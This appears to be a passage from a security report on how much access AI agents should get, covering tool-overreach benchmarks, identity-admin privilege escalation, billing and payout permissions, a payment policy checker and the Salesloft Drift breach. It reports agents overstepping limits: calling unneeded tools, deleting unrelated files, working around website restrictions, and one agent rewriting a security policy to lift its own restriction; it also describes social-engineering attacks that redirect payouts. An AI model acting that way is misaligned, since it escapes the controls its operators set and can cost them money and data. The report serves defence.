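The main measure is the number of tools the agent called divided by the number in the smallest sufficient set. All seven models averaged more than 1, from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Agents made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. DeepSeek-v3's low ratio is less impressive than it looks, because the model also missed more of the necessary tools than any other.

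The wording of the request had the largest effect on how many unnecessary tools the models called. They stayed close to the smallest sufficient set when requests were precise, but called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when requests were vague, even though both kinds of request needed the same tools. Making more tools available also increased the excess, but only up to about 24 tools. Reducing the randomness in the models' output made no significant difference, so the excess doesn't look like chance.

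Zhang, Wan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of costs. Let p be the probability that a task needs a particular tool, u the cost of an unnecessary call, and m the cost of missing a necessary one. Calling the tool has an expected cost of (1 − p)u, and leaving it out has an expected cost of pm. Calling is cheaper whenever

p > u / (u + m).

If missing a useful tool is nine times as bad as calling one needlessly, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being useful. Vague requests push more tools above that threshold. The explanation fits the results, but the researchers came up with it after seeing them and don't claim to have found what happens inside the models. If it is right, agents overreach partly because they treat an incomplete answer as worse than an intrusive one.

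Human judges reviewed 340 of the extra calls and considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. When the request was precise, they considered 93.3% unwanted, though that figure is based on only 30 calls.

The researchers also tested a remedy called SelfAudit, in which the model justifies each planned call using the user's words, then removes the calls it can't justify. On moderate and vague requests, the ratio fell from 2.28 to 1.68, while the share of necessary tools called fell from 94% to 89%. The drop in the ratio came mostly from the removal step. When models only wrote justifications, the ratio rose to 2.42, so an agent's ability to explain why it needs access is weak evidence that it needs that access.

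OverAct's tasks concern retrieving information, but agents also make changes that nobody requested. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless tasks and found that they sometimes deleted unrelated files or rewrote settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in none of the paired scenarios when the prompt explicitly stated what the user had authorised, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. Writing the limits down is worthwhile, but a user can't list everything an agent should leave alone.

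Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal but switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations while it checked its safeguards.

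### Are these just ordinary access-control failures?

A sceptic could reply that the model matters little. If a credential allows refunds of only $50, an agent can't use it to issue one for $10,000, whatever model it runs and whatever text it reads. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, acknowledge that least privilege and protection against confused deputies were well established before AI agents. Auth0 concedes that existing credentials can work well with strict scoping and enforcement. On this view, a company that grants an agent too much access has made a familiar mistake, and changing the model won't correct it.

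OverAct provides good evidence for the sceptic. When the researchers gave models a list of exactly the tools each request needed, the ratio fell to 0.96, and models still called 95% of the necessary tools. When the list allowed extra tools, unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion. The list was only part of the prompt, so a restriction that the service enforces should be even more reliable.

The evidence on the other side comes from experiments that kept the permissions the same and changed the model. In ToolPrivBench, every model had the same tools, yet failure rates ranged from under 10% to 64.9%, and training cut Qwen3-8B's rate by more than half without removing any tool. In AuthorizationBench, rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, with both models in the same harness at high reasoning effort. Caldwell (2026) found in *ScopeBench* that eight models respected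 the stated limits of security-testing tasks between 34.4% and 86.7% of the time, depending on the model.

The software around the model also affects the risk. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that in experiments by Qu and colleagues, products that let agents proceed freely took unrequested actions much more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. This partly supports the sceptic, since a company can change its agent software without waiting for a better model.

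Exact permissions are harder to provide in practice than in OverAct, where the researchers already knew which tools each request needed. People often give an agent its permissions before they know what tasks it will get. Read-only access would have been enough for Emily's request, but she would have to add write access for the agent to delete the messages. If she didn't remove write access afterward, the agent could use it the next time she only wanted advice.

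The sceptic is still right that permissions should be fixed first, because they limit the worst an agent can do, whereas a better model only makes the worst less frequent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did best of the eleven models in ToolPrivBench, but its results imply that it still chose a needlessly powerful tool in about 14 of the 544 scenarios. A company might accept that rate for a calendar scope, but not for one that lets the agent delete its customer database.

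## What can go wrong when an agent can manage users and roles?

Most scopes limit the damage an agent can do. An agent with access to one calendar can ruin that calendar, but it can't read the payroll. Some scopes for managing users and roles don't have this limit, because an agent can use them to give itself or someone else permissions beyond its original grant. Security engineers call this privilege escalation.

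The clearest example is RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory, which lets a program assign and revoke Entra roles, which are sets of administrative rights. The highest role, Global Administrator, controls the whole tenant. *RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory*, a page on Microsoft Graph Permissions Explorer, a reference site built from Microsoft's documentation, includes the warning that permissions of this kind let an application "grant additional privileges to itself". Microsoft also gives this warning for AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All.

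An agent with a scope like this could obtain permissions beyond those an administrator approved. To find out what the agent could do, the administrator has to add every role and permission it could obtain with the approved ones, then everything it could obtain with those, until there is nothing left to add. A calendar scope adds nothing to the approved list, but the application permission RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory expands it to cover the whole tenant. The delegated permission of the same name is still limited to the signed-in user's own rights.

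An agent may expand its own permissions without any attacker, simply because it lacks one it needs to finish a task. VentureBeat (2026) reports an incident that George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described at a conference. At one of the 50 largest US companies, the chief executive's AI agent lacked the permissions to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. Every identity check passed, and the company found the change by accident. This account is second-hand, doesn't name the company, and comes from a firm that sells monitoring for agents. But it fits the pattern in ToolPrivBench, where models turned to administrator tools after ordinary ones failed.

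### Four powers over users and applications

These scopes grant four main powers, each with its own typical harm. The table gives one or two examples from Microsoft and Okta for each power.

| Power | Microsoft | Okta | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign roles | RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory | okta.roles.manage | Takeover of the tenant |
| Grant permissions to applications | AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All | okta.appGrants.manage | Takeover through an application |
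| Manage applications and their credentials | Application.ReadWrite.All | okta.apps.manage | Access that outlives the agent |
| Create, suspend or reset accounts | User.EnableDisableAccount.All, User-PasswordProfile.ReadWrite.All | okta.users.manage | Staff locked out, or former staff let back in |

Other services divide these powers differently. Google Workspace has admin.directory.rolemanagement for administrator roles and admin.directory.user for accounts, while Slack's admin.apps:write lets a program approve other apps. Scopes in the same row aren't exact equivalents. Microsoft has separate permissions for disabling accounts and resetting passwords, but okta.users.manage covers creating users and managing everyone's profile and credentials.

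### Takeover of the tenant

If an agent appoints the wrong administrator, removing that person's role may not undo the mistake, because the new administrator may already have appointed others or approved new applications. The damage can also spread beyond office software. According to a white paper from Google Cloud, a Global Administrator can take control of all the company's subscriptions to Azure, Microsoft's service for renting servers and storage.

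Some ready-made agents can create administrators. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* describes a flaw in ServiceNow's business software that could have let an attacker use one to create a user and make that user an administrator.

An agent that can grant permissions to applications can get the same result without creating a new human administrator. AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All lets a program give itself any application permission in Microsoft Graph, including the permission to assign roles. According to Robbins (2024), in *Directory.ReadWrite.All Is Not As Powerful As You Might Think*, AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All is the only permission that also bypasses administrator consent. A company that relies on consent screens to control its agents therefore loses that control over any agent with this permission.

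In early 2024, Microsoft disclosed a breach in which intruders used this power against it. No AI agent was involved. According to SpecterOps' *Microsoft Breach* (2024), the intruders' malicious applications received an Exchange permission called full_access_as_app, which let them open every Microsoft employee's mailbox at any time. SpecterOps, the security company where Robbins works, concludes that the intruders also had complete control of the corporate tenant, which would have let them take more than the mailboxes.

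### Access that outlives the agent

Each application acts in an Entra tenant through an identity called a *service principal*. Application.ReadWrite.All lets a program manage the credentials of these identities, though not approve new permissions for them. Microsoft warns that an application with this permission can act as other applications and use their privileges. For example, an agent that renews an expiring credential for the company's backup service could use the new credential to read everything that service can read.

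That credential would keep working after the company shut the agent down. Revoking the agent's own tokens ends its direct access but doesn't cancel a secret the agent created for another application. An administrator would have to search for credentials the agent had added, and would need records of them.

Companies also forget to revoke the agents' own credentials. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told VentureBeat about "ghost agents", which companies try out and abandon while their credentials stay active. A ghost agent that can manage applications' credentials is far more dangerous than one that can only read one folder, because it leaves a way into every application in the tenant.

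Revoking a permission may not remove all the access that came with it. Before a change that Microsoft finished rolling out in January 2021, an application that received Directory.ReadWrite.All also received the Directory Writers role. Removing the permission doesn't remove the role, so if a company reuses an old integration for an agent, the agent may have access that the integration's list of permissions doesn't show.

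Microsoft created a role called Agent ID Administrator for people who manage AI agents' identities. In February 2026 the security company Silverfort found that a holder of the role could also take over service principals unrelated to agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* suggests that this happened because Microsoft built agent identities on service principals, and the limits on the role didn't reliably separate the two.

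The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft finished fixing the fault on 9 April 2026 and that such attempts now produce a "Forbidden" error. Few companies had assigned the role, but about 99% of the customer tenants that Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal that a holder of the role could have taken over. More than half used agent identities, and almost half of those tenants had over 100.

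### Staff locked out, former staff let back in

A Texas case gives some idea of what a mass password reset costs. In May 2021, an IT contractor who had just lost his job got back into his employer's network by impersonating another contractor and ran a script that reset about 2,500 passwords. Thousands of employees and contractors across the country couldn't use their computers (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer’s network in retaliation*, 2026). The losses exceeded $862,000, including idle staff, disrupted customer service and the labour of restoring the network.

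The contractor acted out of spite, but an agent could cause the same outage by mistake. Suppose an administrator asks an agent to reset the sales team's passwords after a phishing attack, and the agent resets everyone's in the company. Each account takes only a few minutes to repair, but repairing 2,500 takes a lot of staff time.

Recovery is harder still if the agent has also disabled the administrators' accounts. Companies often keep emergency *break-glass* accounts for this situation, but an agent with permission to disable every account may be able to disable those too.

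An agent can also mistakenly give people access, because User.DeleteRestore.All covers restoring deleted accounts as well as deleting them. When asked to set up a returning contractor, an agent might restore their old account, along with access they no longer need, instead of creating a new one. It might also restore the account of a former employee with the same name, and nobody may notice until that person uses it.

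Attackers exploited Instagram's AI support chatbot, which could help people recover accounts, from 17 April 2026 until Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* puts the number of people affected at 20,225. According to The Decoder, a faulty recovery tool let the attackers have password reset links sent to unverified email addresses.

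The true number of compromised accounts may be lower than 20,225, which The Decoder reports as a minimum. In a notice to authorities in Nebraska, Meta described its count of 37 users there as an upper bound, because some account owners may have requested the resets themselves. That count includes only accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Instagram is a consumer service, but a company's help-desk agent could fail in the same way if it can reset passwords and nothing outside the model checks who is asking.

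### What puts a permission in tier 0?

Emilien Socchi, a security researcher, sorts Microsoft's application permissions into tiers by what an attacker could achieve with them. *Tier 0*, which he calls the "Family of Global Admins", contains the permissions that can lead, directly or indirectly, to full administrative control. Maester's *Apps with high-risk permissions having a direct path to Global Admin*, the documentation for a test that checks tenants for these permissions, includes a shortened copy of the tier 0 list from March 2025. The copy lists 27 permissions, 7 with a direct path to full control and 20 with an indirect one.

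Three of the seven direct permissions let a program disable accounts, delete and restore them, or change the sign-in rules, but give it no new authority. Socchi calls them "Global-Admin-like" and includes them because a program could use any of them to lock everyone out of the tenant. His tier 0 therefore covers permissions that can make a tenant unusable as well as those that can be used to take it over.

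The indirect permissions are more varied. Some let a program act as another identity or change who belongs to a group. RoleManagementPolicy.ReadWrite.Directory lets a program remove safeguards on role assignments, such as the need for an administrator's approval, though it doesn't let the program assign roles itself. The list also includes permissions from other classes of scope. DeviceManagementConfiguration.ReadWrite.All is on it because whoever controls the settings on an administrator's laptop may be able to act as that administrator.

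"Indirect" describes the route and does not necessarily mean "less dangerous", because an indirect route may still be likely to work. The last column of this table summarizes what Maester and Robbins report about six of the permissions.

| Permission | Socchi's label | What else does full control require? |
|---|---|---|
| RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory | Direct | Nothing |
| AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All | Indirect | Nothing |
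| Application.ReadWrite.All | Indirect | Another application with stronger permissions |
| Directory.ReadWrite.All | Indirect | An ordinary group with powerful access outside Entra |
| User.ReadWrite.All | Indirect | A group with powerful access that admits people according to their profiles |
| Policy.ReadWrite.AuthenticationMethod | Indirect | A second powerful permission |

AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All counts as indirect only because a program must first give itself another permission, which it can always do. With Application.ReadWrite.All, the program needs a more privileged application to act as, and Silverfort's 99% figure suggests that most tenants have one. The next two permissions can be much more dangerous in one tenant than in another, depending on how the company has set up its groups.

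A company may have good reason to grant a tier 0 permission. Maester itself needs one of the 27 to check how a tenant schedules its administrator roles, and says there are several other legitimate uses. It advises administrators to ask whether a less critical permission would be enough, and to be strictest with applications from outside vendors.

The list also needs regular updates. A copy on PowerShell Gallery, a repository of administrative software, is dated May 2025 and includes Application.ReadUpdate.All, which isn't in Maester's copy. A company that screens its agents against an old list could approve a newer permission that belongs in tier 0.

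### How powerful is Directory.ReadWrite.All?

Directory.ReadWrite.All lets a program read and change much of the data in a company's directory. Microsoft equates it with full control of the tenant, and many security guides have done the same. Robbins tested the claim in February 2024 and concluded it was wrong.

Robbins set up service principals with different combinations of permissions and checked whether each could become the owner of another application's identity. One with both Directory.ReadWrite.All and Application.ReadWrite.All succeeded, but one with only Directory.ReadWrite.All failed on both the standard and beta versions of Microsoft's API. He ran similar tests on the other operations he thought an attacker would want.

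Robbins found that the permission by itself doesn't let a program make itself a Global Administrator, grant itself an application permission, reset anyone's password or add a credential to an application. It does let a program create users and add members and owners to ordinary groups. He therefore compares it to Groups Administrator, a much weaker role than Global Administrator.

The result depends on whether the group is role-assignable. A company can assign Entra roles only to groups it has marked this way, and Microsoft protects their membership. According to 7ASecurity (2026), only a Global Administrator or a Privileged Role Administrator can manage that membership, although TrustedSec points out that a group's owner can change it too. Robbins found that Directory.ReadWrite.All didn't allow adding members or owners to these groups.

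Ordinary groups can still give access to important systems. They can't hold Entra roles, but they can hold rights in Azure, and Robbins has seen cases where those rights led back to Global Administrator. Socchi's list adds that other companies' software may use the same groups to decide who gets access. If members of a group called Payroll can use the payroll system, an agent that can edit the group can give anyone access to that system without holding any payroll scope.

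Even after Robbins published his tests, Microsoft's permissions reference still equates the permission with a global administrator's access. Yet by Microsoft's own description, the application form doesn't allow deleting users or groups, and the delegated form also doesn't allow resetting passwords. Microsoft now says in a notice that it doesn't recommend directory permissions and might retire them. Socchi's list, published a year after the tests, supports Robbins's account of the mechanism because the route it gives uses ordinary groups, but it still puts the permission in tier 0.

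Part of Microsoft's claim may still be true despite the tests. Microsoft says that the permission lets programs manage other applications' authorisation, and the published tables that Xu analysed list it as sufficient to create grants of delegated permissions. Robbins showed that a program can't use it to grant itself *application* permissions, but his lists of what the permission does and doesn't allow don't mention delegated ones. A delegated grant gives a program no more access than the user it acts for, but that user could be an administrator.

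Robbins has the better case on the main point. Directory.ReadWrite.All doesn't guarantee full control, but RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory and AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All do. He worries that administrators who focus on the first, more famous permission will overlook the other two. A company reviewing its agents should look for those two first. It can then judge Directory.ReadWrite.All by checking what the company's ordinary groups give access to, which may be very little or nearly everything.

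### The onboarding agent

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees hires ten people a month and wants an agent to create their accounts. The agent reads each new hire's form and fills in a name, job title and department. It runs overnight with nobody signed in, so it needs an application permission. The company gives it User.ReadWrite.All, which seems to fit the job.

The agent's task is to create ten accounts a month, but the permission also lets it edit the 2,000 existing ones. Until recently, applications that created users had to rely on broad permissions such as this one, according to AdminDroid, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365. Office 365 IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) reports that a narrower permission, User.Create, is now available.

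One night the form is for a new accountant called Maria Santos, but the company already employs a lawyer with that name. The agent finds the lawyer's account, assumes that an earlier attempt created it with the wrong department, and changes the department from Legal to Finance.

The wrong department on the lawyer's profile may also change what the lawyer can access. Entra lets companies create *dynamic groups*, which add and remove members automatically based on details such as their department. If the company uses these groups to control access, the lawyer loses the legal files and gains the finance systems. The agent doesn't edit any role or group directly, and the log entry for its action shows only a profile edit.

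Socchi includes User.ReadWrite.All in tier 0 for the same reason. If a dynamic group holds powerful rights in Azure, a program that can edit profiles can change who gets those rights. New hires write the forms that the agent reads, so prompt injection could also influence who gets them.

The agent couldn't have edited the lawyer's profile if it only had permission to create accounts. It could still enter the wrong department for the new accountant, and membership in a dynamic group would be based on that error too. Before approving even the narrower permission, the company needs to know which profile details its groups depend on and what access those groups grant.

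## What can go wrong when an agent can change billing or move money?

A billing scope rarely lets an agent gain more authority, but the agent can lose a lot of money with the authority it already has. "Billing" covers three separate powers: changing what the company buys, changing what its customers pay, and moving money.

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, splits these powers into many permissions. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, a company can create a key for a program and choose None, Read or Write for each kind of record. Stripe recommends these restricted keys for agents instead of its secret keys, which don't have these limits.

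The table shows seven write permissions from Stripe's *API permissions reference* and one operation from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers and AI models. The last column is a judgement, based partly on the cancel and reverse operations that Stripe lists.

| Power | Permission | What it allows | Who can undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's purchases | RunInstances (AWS) | Starting servers | The company can stop the servers, but only AWS can reduce the bill |
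| Company's purchases | terminal_hardware_order_write | Ordering card readers | The company, if it cancels in time |
| Customers' charges | plan_write | Setting prices | The company, by correcting the price and refunding customers |
| Customers' charges | subscription_write | Starting, changing, pausing and cancelling subscriptions | The company in part, though a cancelled customer may not come back |
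| Customers' charges | invoice_write | Creating, editing and collecting invoices | The company, by voiding the invoice or refunding the payment |
| Moving money | charge_write | Refunding customers | Sometimes the company, by cancelling the refund; otherwise the customer has to pay again |
| Moving money | payout_write | Sending a Stripe balance to a bank account | Sometimes the company, by cancelling or reversing the payout |
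| Moving money | connected_account_write | Changing the bank details of a seller on the company's platform | The company can restore the details, but needs the recipient or a bank to return any money already sent |

A permission's name doesn't always show what it allows. Removing a discount from a subscription requires customer_write, not subscription_write. If a company gives an agent customer_write to correct addresses, the agent can also remove discounts and so raise what some customers pay.

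### Runaway spending

The permissions that cost a company the most may not be labeled as billing permissions. On AWS, a program spends money by calling RunInstances to start servers or InvokeModel to run an AI model, but an administrator may think of both as technical permissions.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent that overspent this way in May 2026. Its operator gave it full access to AWS and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network. The agent chose five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, then repeatedly reapplied its set-up template, which duplicated everything. The operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30. People discussing the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, though it had no obvious duty to.

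A more expensive case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company Mandiant. Churchill (2026) gives the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial company had an agent reconciling its accounts. When the agent hit a corrupted value and its formatting tool failed, it kept trying to fix the record. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. The agent could write to the company's billing databases, but the charges came from the calls themselves.

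Both agents ran up their bills without an attacker. Several other bills of similar or larger size involved one, so they are weaker evidence about agents. InfoQ also reports a $14,000 charge in one day after someone stole a small agency's AWS keys, and *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports losses of over $100,000 in a day from stolen AI access. These cases show how quickly charges can build up on a credential, whoever is using it.

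A budget may not prevent a large bill. According to InfoQ, AWS Budgets acts on billing data that can lag by 24 hours. One Google Cloud customer with a budget of about $7 received a bill for more than $18,000 after an attacker used an exposed key (Tom's Hardware, *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*). Google Cloud announced spending caps for its budgets in July 2026 (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*).

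A company can react faster by watching actions instead of costs. AWS records a RunInstances call within minutes, and a company can also block large servers. The DN42 agent could still have started too many small ones, but its mistake would have cost much less.

An agent can also do harm by spending too little. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its software costs, and the agent downgrades a plan that looks underused. Staff may lose a feature they need, or the company's website may stop working when it reaches the cheaper plan's usage limit. The company can usually buy the old plan again, but it can't recover the lost working hours, and some providers delete data after a cancellation.

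### Wrong charges to customers

Suppose an agent has plan_write and subscription_write, and a manager asks it to move 1,000 subscribers to a new price of $49. The agent enters $490. At the next renewal, the company overcharges its customers by $441,000.

The company can refund the overcharge, but by then some customers will have paid overdraft fees and others will have left. Undercharging is harder to fix. If the agent enters $4.90, the company has to ask 1,000 people for more money, and it may decide to absorb the loss.

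The invoice_write permission carries a similar risk because Stripe's Write setting doesn't separate editing invoices from collecting payment. An agent given the permission to correct invoice descriptions can also finalise an invoice, take payment for it, or mark it as uncollectible.

### Redirected payments

On Stripe, a payout sends an account's balance to a bank account already on file. An agent with only payout_write could pay out at the wrong time and leave the company short of funds for refunds, but the money would still reach the expected account. Fraud becomes much easier if the agent can change the bank details. On a marketplace, an agent with connected_account_write could replace a seller's bank account, and the next scheduled payout would go to the new one even if the agent didn't have payout_write.

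Fraudsters have long tricked employees by posing as a supplier or colleague with new bank details. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, tested whether similar messages work on agents, using a simulated payment assistant and no real money. The messages presented the change as a routine finance update, because models recognise blunt requests to pay an attacker more easily. Two inexpensive models, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini, each tried to make the unauthorised payout in all ten of their trials.

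Cheaper models seem to be more vulnerable. In a wider test of 27 models, the 12 that Mellafe Zuvic classed as cost-optimised attempted the unauthorised action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. The gap has no published margin of error, and results varied widely among the flagships, with gemini-3.1-pro-preview never attempting the action. The gap matters for billing because companies may prefer cheap models for routine work such as refunds.

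There is little public evidence of such fraud outside simulations. The clearest documented cases of agents causing financial loss in 2025 and 2026 involve cloud bills, not refunds or payouts sent to the wrong person. Companies have little reason to publicise misdirected payments, and few may have let agents issue refunds or payouts at all, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of how often misdirected payments will happen.

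The rules for getting money back are also unsettled. Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) calls the legal protections for purchases by agents "murky". Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records that can show what information each participant saw, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that these records don't help when an agent buys something its owner didn't approve.

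### Do agent frameworks check the amount?

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic also audited the public code of three widely available products: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which gives agents ready-made tools for Stripe. The audit examined whether, after the model requests an action, the software checks the exact values against a policy before carrying it out.

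All three limit which tools an agent has, but none checks the values in each call by default. LangChain finds the tool the model named, usually checks the input's format, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same. A bank account number in the right format therefore passes, whether it belongs to the company's supplier or to a thief.

The Stripe toolkit lets a company choose which actions to allow and use a restricted key. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies. The audit covered only the toolkit's public code, not any checks on Stripe's own servers.

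These are defaults, and a developer can add a check or a human approval step to any of the three. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call them software vulnerabilities. The danger is that a developer may assume the framework has checked an amount when it has only checked that the amount is a number.

### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic built a program called ScopeGate to supply the missing check. It sits between the model and the tools, and no language model takes part in its decisions. It has five stages:

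1. *Scope:* the policy must list the tool.
2. *Authorisation:* restricted values, such as the destination account, must be on an approved list.
3. *Money ceiling:* the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and the limit for one call.
4. *Idempotency:* where the policy requires it, the request must carry a key that lets the payment service recognise a repeat and avoid paying twice.
5. *Default deny:* ScopeGate refuses anything that fails an earlier stage or causes an error.

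The operator writes the policy, and nothing in it may come from a model. Otherwise, a message that got the model to change a bank account could also get it to approve the new account.

In the main demonstration, set in a simulated business, LangChain carried out a request to change a payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate rejected the same request at the second stage. It also rejected all 48 requests designed to get past it with tricks such as lookalike characters and misspelled tool names.

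These tests exposed a mistake in an early version of ScopeGate. It checked whether the amount was greater than the ceiling, but NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", is never greater than anything, so requests with that amount passed. ScopeGate now allows a request only after checking that the amount is within range.

Mellafe Zuvic then had a model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate 40 times, using the reason for each refusal to plan its next attempt. Of the 40 requests, 29 were unauthorised, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine were malformed, and two were harmless and went through. ScopeGate also refused every unauthorised payout in the payment assistant trials.

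This is good evidence that a simple check can stop a redirected payment even when the model has been completely fooled. The evidence that ScopeGate doesn't obstruct ordinary work is weaker. It refused none of the ten legitimate calls, but a system that refused an average of one in ten would still get a perfect score about a third of the time. Mellafe Zuvic also designed the tool and the tests.

### Why a scope can't hold a $500 ceiling

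ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each call, so it doesn't limit the total. A faulty support agent that issues 100 refunds a minute at $50 each would cost the company $5,000 a minute without exceeding a ceiling of $50 per refund. The idempotency check wouldn't stop it either if each refund had its own key. This rate is realistic, since the accounting agent in Mandiant's case averaged over 250 calls a minute.

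A ceiling of $500 on the total would stop the agent after ten refunds, or six seconds. The rule is to allow a refund of *a* dollars only if

S + a ≤ 500,

where *S* is the total refunded so far. Some program has to keep *S* up to date, and it must reserve the money for one refund before it checks the next. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass when only $50 is left.

A scope can't limit the size or number of refunds because the service checks only that the token includes the scope, so the eleventh refund passes the same check as the first. The scope contains neither the amount of the current refund nor a record of earlier ones. A provider could create a scope called "refunds up to $500", but the provider's software would still have to track the amounts.

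*RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) explains that OAuth scopes can't express a request such as transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. The standard adds a field called authorization_details, where a program can state the amount, the currency and the recipient's account. This suits a single payment that the user approves in advance. A support agent doesn't know which refunds it will have to issue when it is granted access, so it would need either a new approval for each one or a service that keeps a running total.

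Ceilings are also harder to apply to cloud spending. A refund request includes the amount, but a request to start a server doesn't include the cost, because that depends on how long the server runs.

Stripe offers a partial solution. According to Stripe's *API keys*, a company can tag a restricted key as belonging to an agent, which leaves the key's permissions unchanged but automatically applies approval rules. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* says that, by default, a person must approve refunds, payouts, outgoing payments and transfers, currency conversions, and subscription cancellations.

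A company still has to check what the defaults leave out. *API keys* says they cover changes to account configuration, but the published list doesn't include changes to bank accounts. The company can add a rule for those. There is no rule at all for changing a price or editing an invoice, so the $490 mistake could go through without anyone's approval.

The company can also approximate the $500 ceiling by changing the default refund rule. The rule could require a person to approve any refund over $50 and every refund after the first ten in a day. The agent could then refund at most $500 a day on its own, but a customer owed $5 might have to wait for approval if the agent had already made ten refunds that day.

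## What can go wrong when an agent can read or export data in bulk?

An agent with read-only access can leak what it reads, and nobody can undo a leak. This risk can be easy to overlook because the agent can't delete a file, change a price or appoint an administrator.

Reading can also lead to further access. People leave passwords and keys in emails, shared documents and support tickets, and many services let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. Anyone who can read an employee's mail may therefore be able to sign in to her accounts on other services, even though the mail scope doesn't cover them.

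### One file or all of them

The table compares narrow and broad read access in four products. SharePoint is the part of Microsoft 365 where companies share documents.

| Service | Narrower access | Broader access |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 mail | Mail.Read, delegated: the signed-in user's mailbox | Mail.Read, application: every mailbox in the organisation |
| Microsoft 365 files | Files.Read, delegated: the signed-in user's files | Files.Read.All, application: files in every SharePoint site |
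| Gmail | gmail.metadata: headers and labels | gmail.readonly: the user's full messages |
| Google Drive | drive.file: files the user opens with the application | drive.readonly: every file in the user's Drive |
| Slack | channels:history: public channels the application has joined | discovery:read: conversations across the organisation |
| Salesforce | api, on an account that can open a few kinds of record | api, on an account that can open every record |

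Salesforce's api scope lets an agent open any record, of any type, that the connected account can open, so a company has to restrict the account itself.

Administrators can narrow some broad scopes. According to Microsoft, they can restrict an application with Mail.Read to chosen mailboxes. Mail.ReadBasic excludes message bodies and attachments, so it may suit an agent that only measures how quickly staff reply. Lists.SelectedOperations.Selected gives access only to the SharePoint lists that the company picks.

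Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request a broad Drive scope if their application only handles specific files. But an AI assistant often needs permission to search all of a user's files, because someone who asks it to find the latest supplier contract may not know which file to select.

None of these scopes limits how much a program may read. If an agent can open any support case a customer asks about, it can open all of them one by one. In Salesforce, the api scope also covers the bulk export interface, which can copy them all in minutes.

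### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, thieves used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, to copy data from hundreds of companies. They used the tokens in their own scripts, so the agent itself didn't disclose the data. A chat agent's permissions can expose this much data when someone else obtains its tokens.

The break-in started months earlier. Clari/Salesloft, which owns Drift, reports on its *Trust Center* security page that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

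*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents findings from Google's threat intelligence group. From at least 8 to 18 August, an intruder exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce tenants, using queries that covered customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. The intruder then searched the copies for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruder's main aim was to collect credentials.

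Cloudflare (2025), which provides network services for websites, published a detailed account of its own breach. Visitors to its website could contact the company through Drift, an agent connected to the Salesforce tenant where Cloudflare kept its support cases. The intruder entered that tenant on 12 August and spent several days counting records, studying how Cloudflare handled cases and checking how many requests the API allowed.

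On 17 August, the intruder ran a bulk export that copied the text of the support cases, but not the attachments, in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. The intruder deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

Some customers had pasted credentials into support cases, though Cloudflare doesn't ask them to. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

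A chatbot that passes on visitors' questions probably doesn't need to read every support case. If Drift's Salesforce account had lacked permission to read old cases, the intruder could not have used Drift's token to copy them.

### How many companies lost data?

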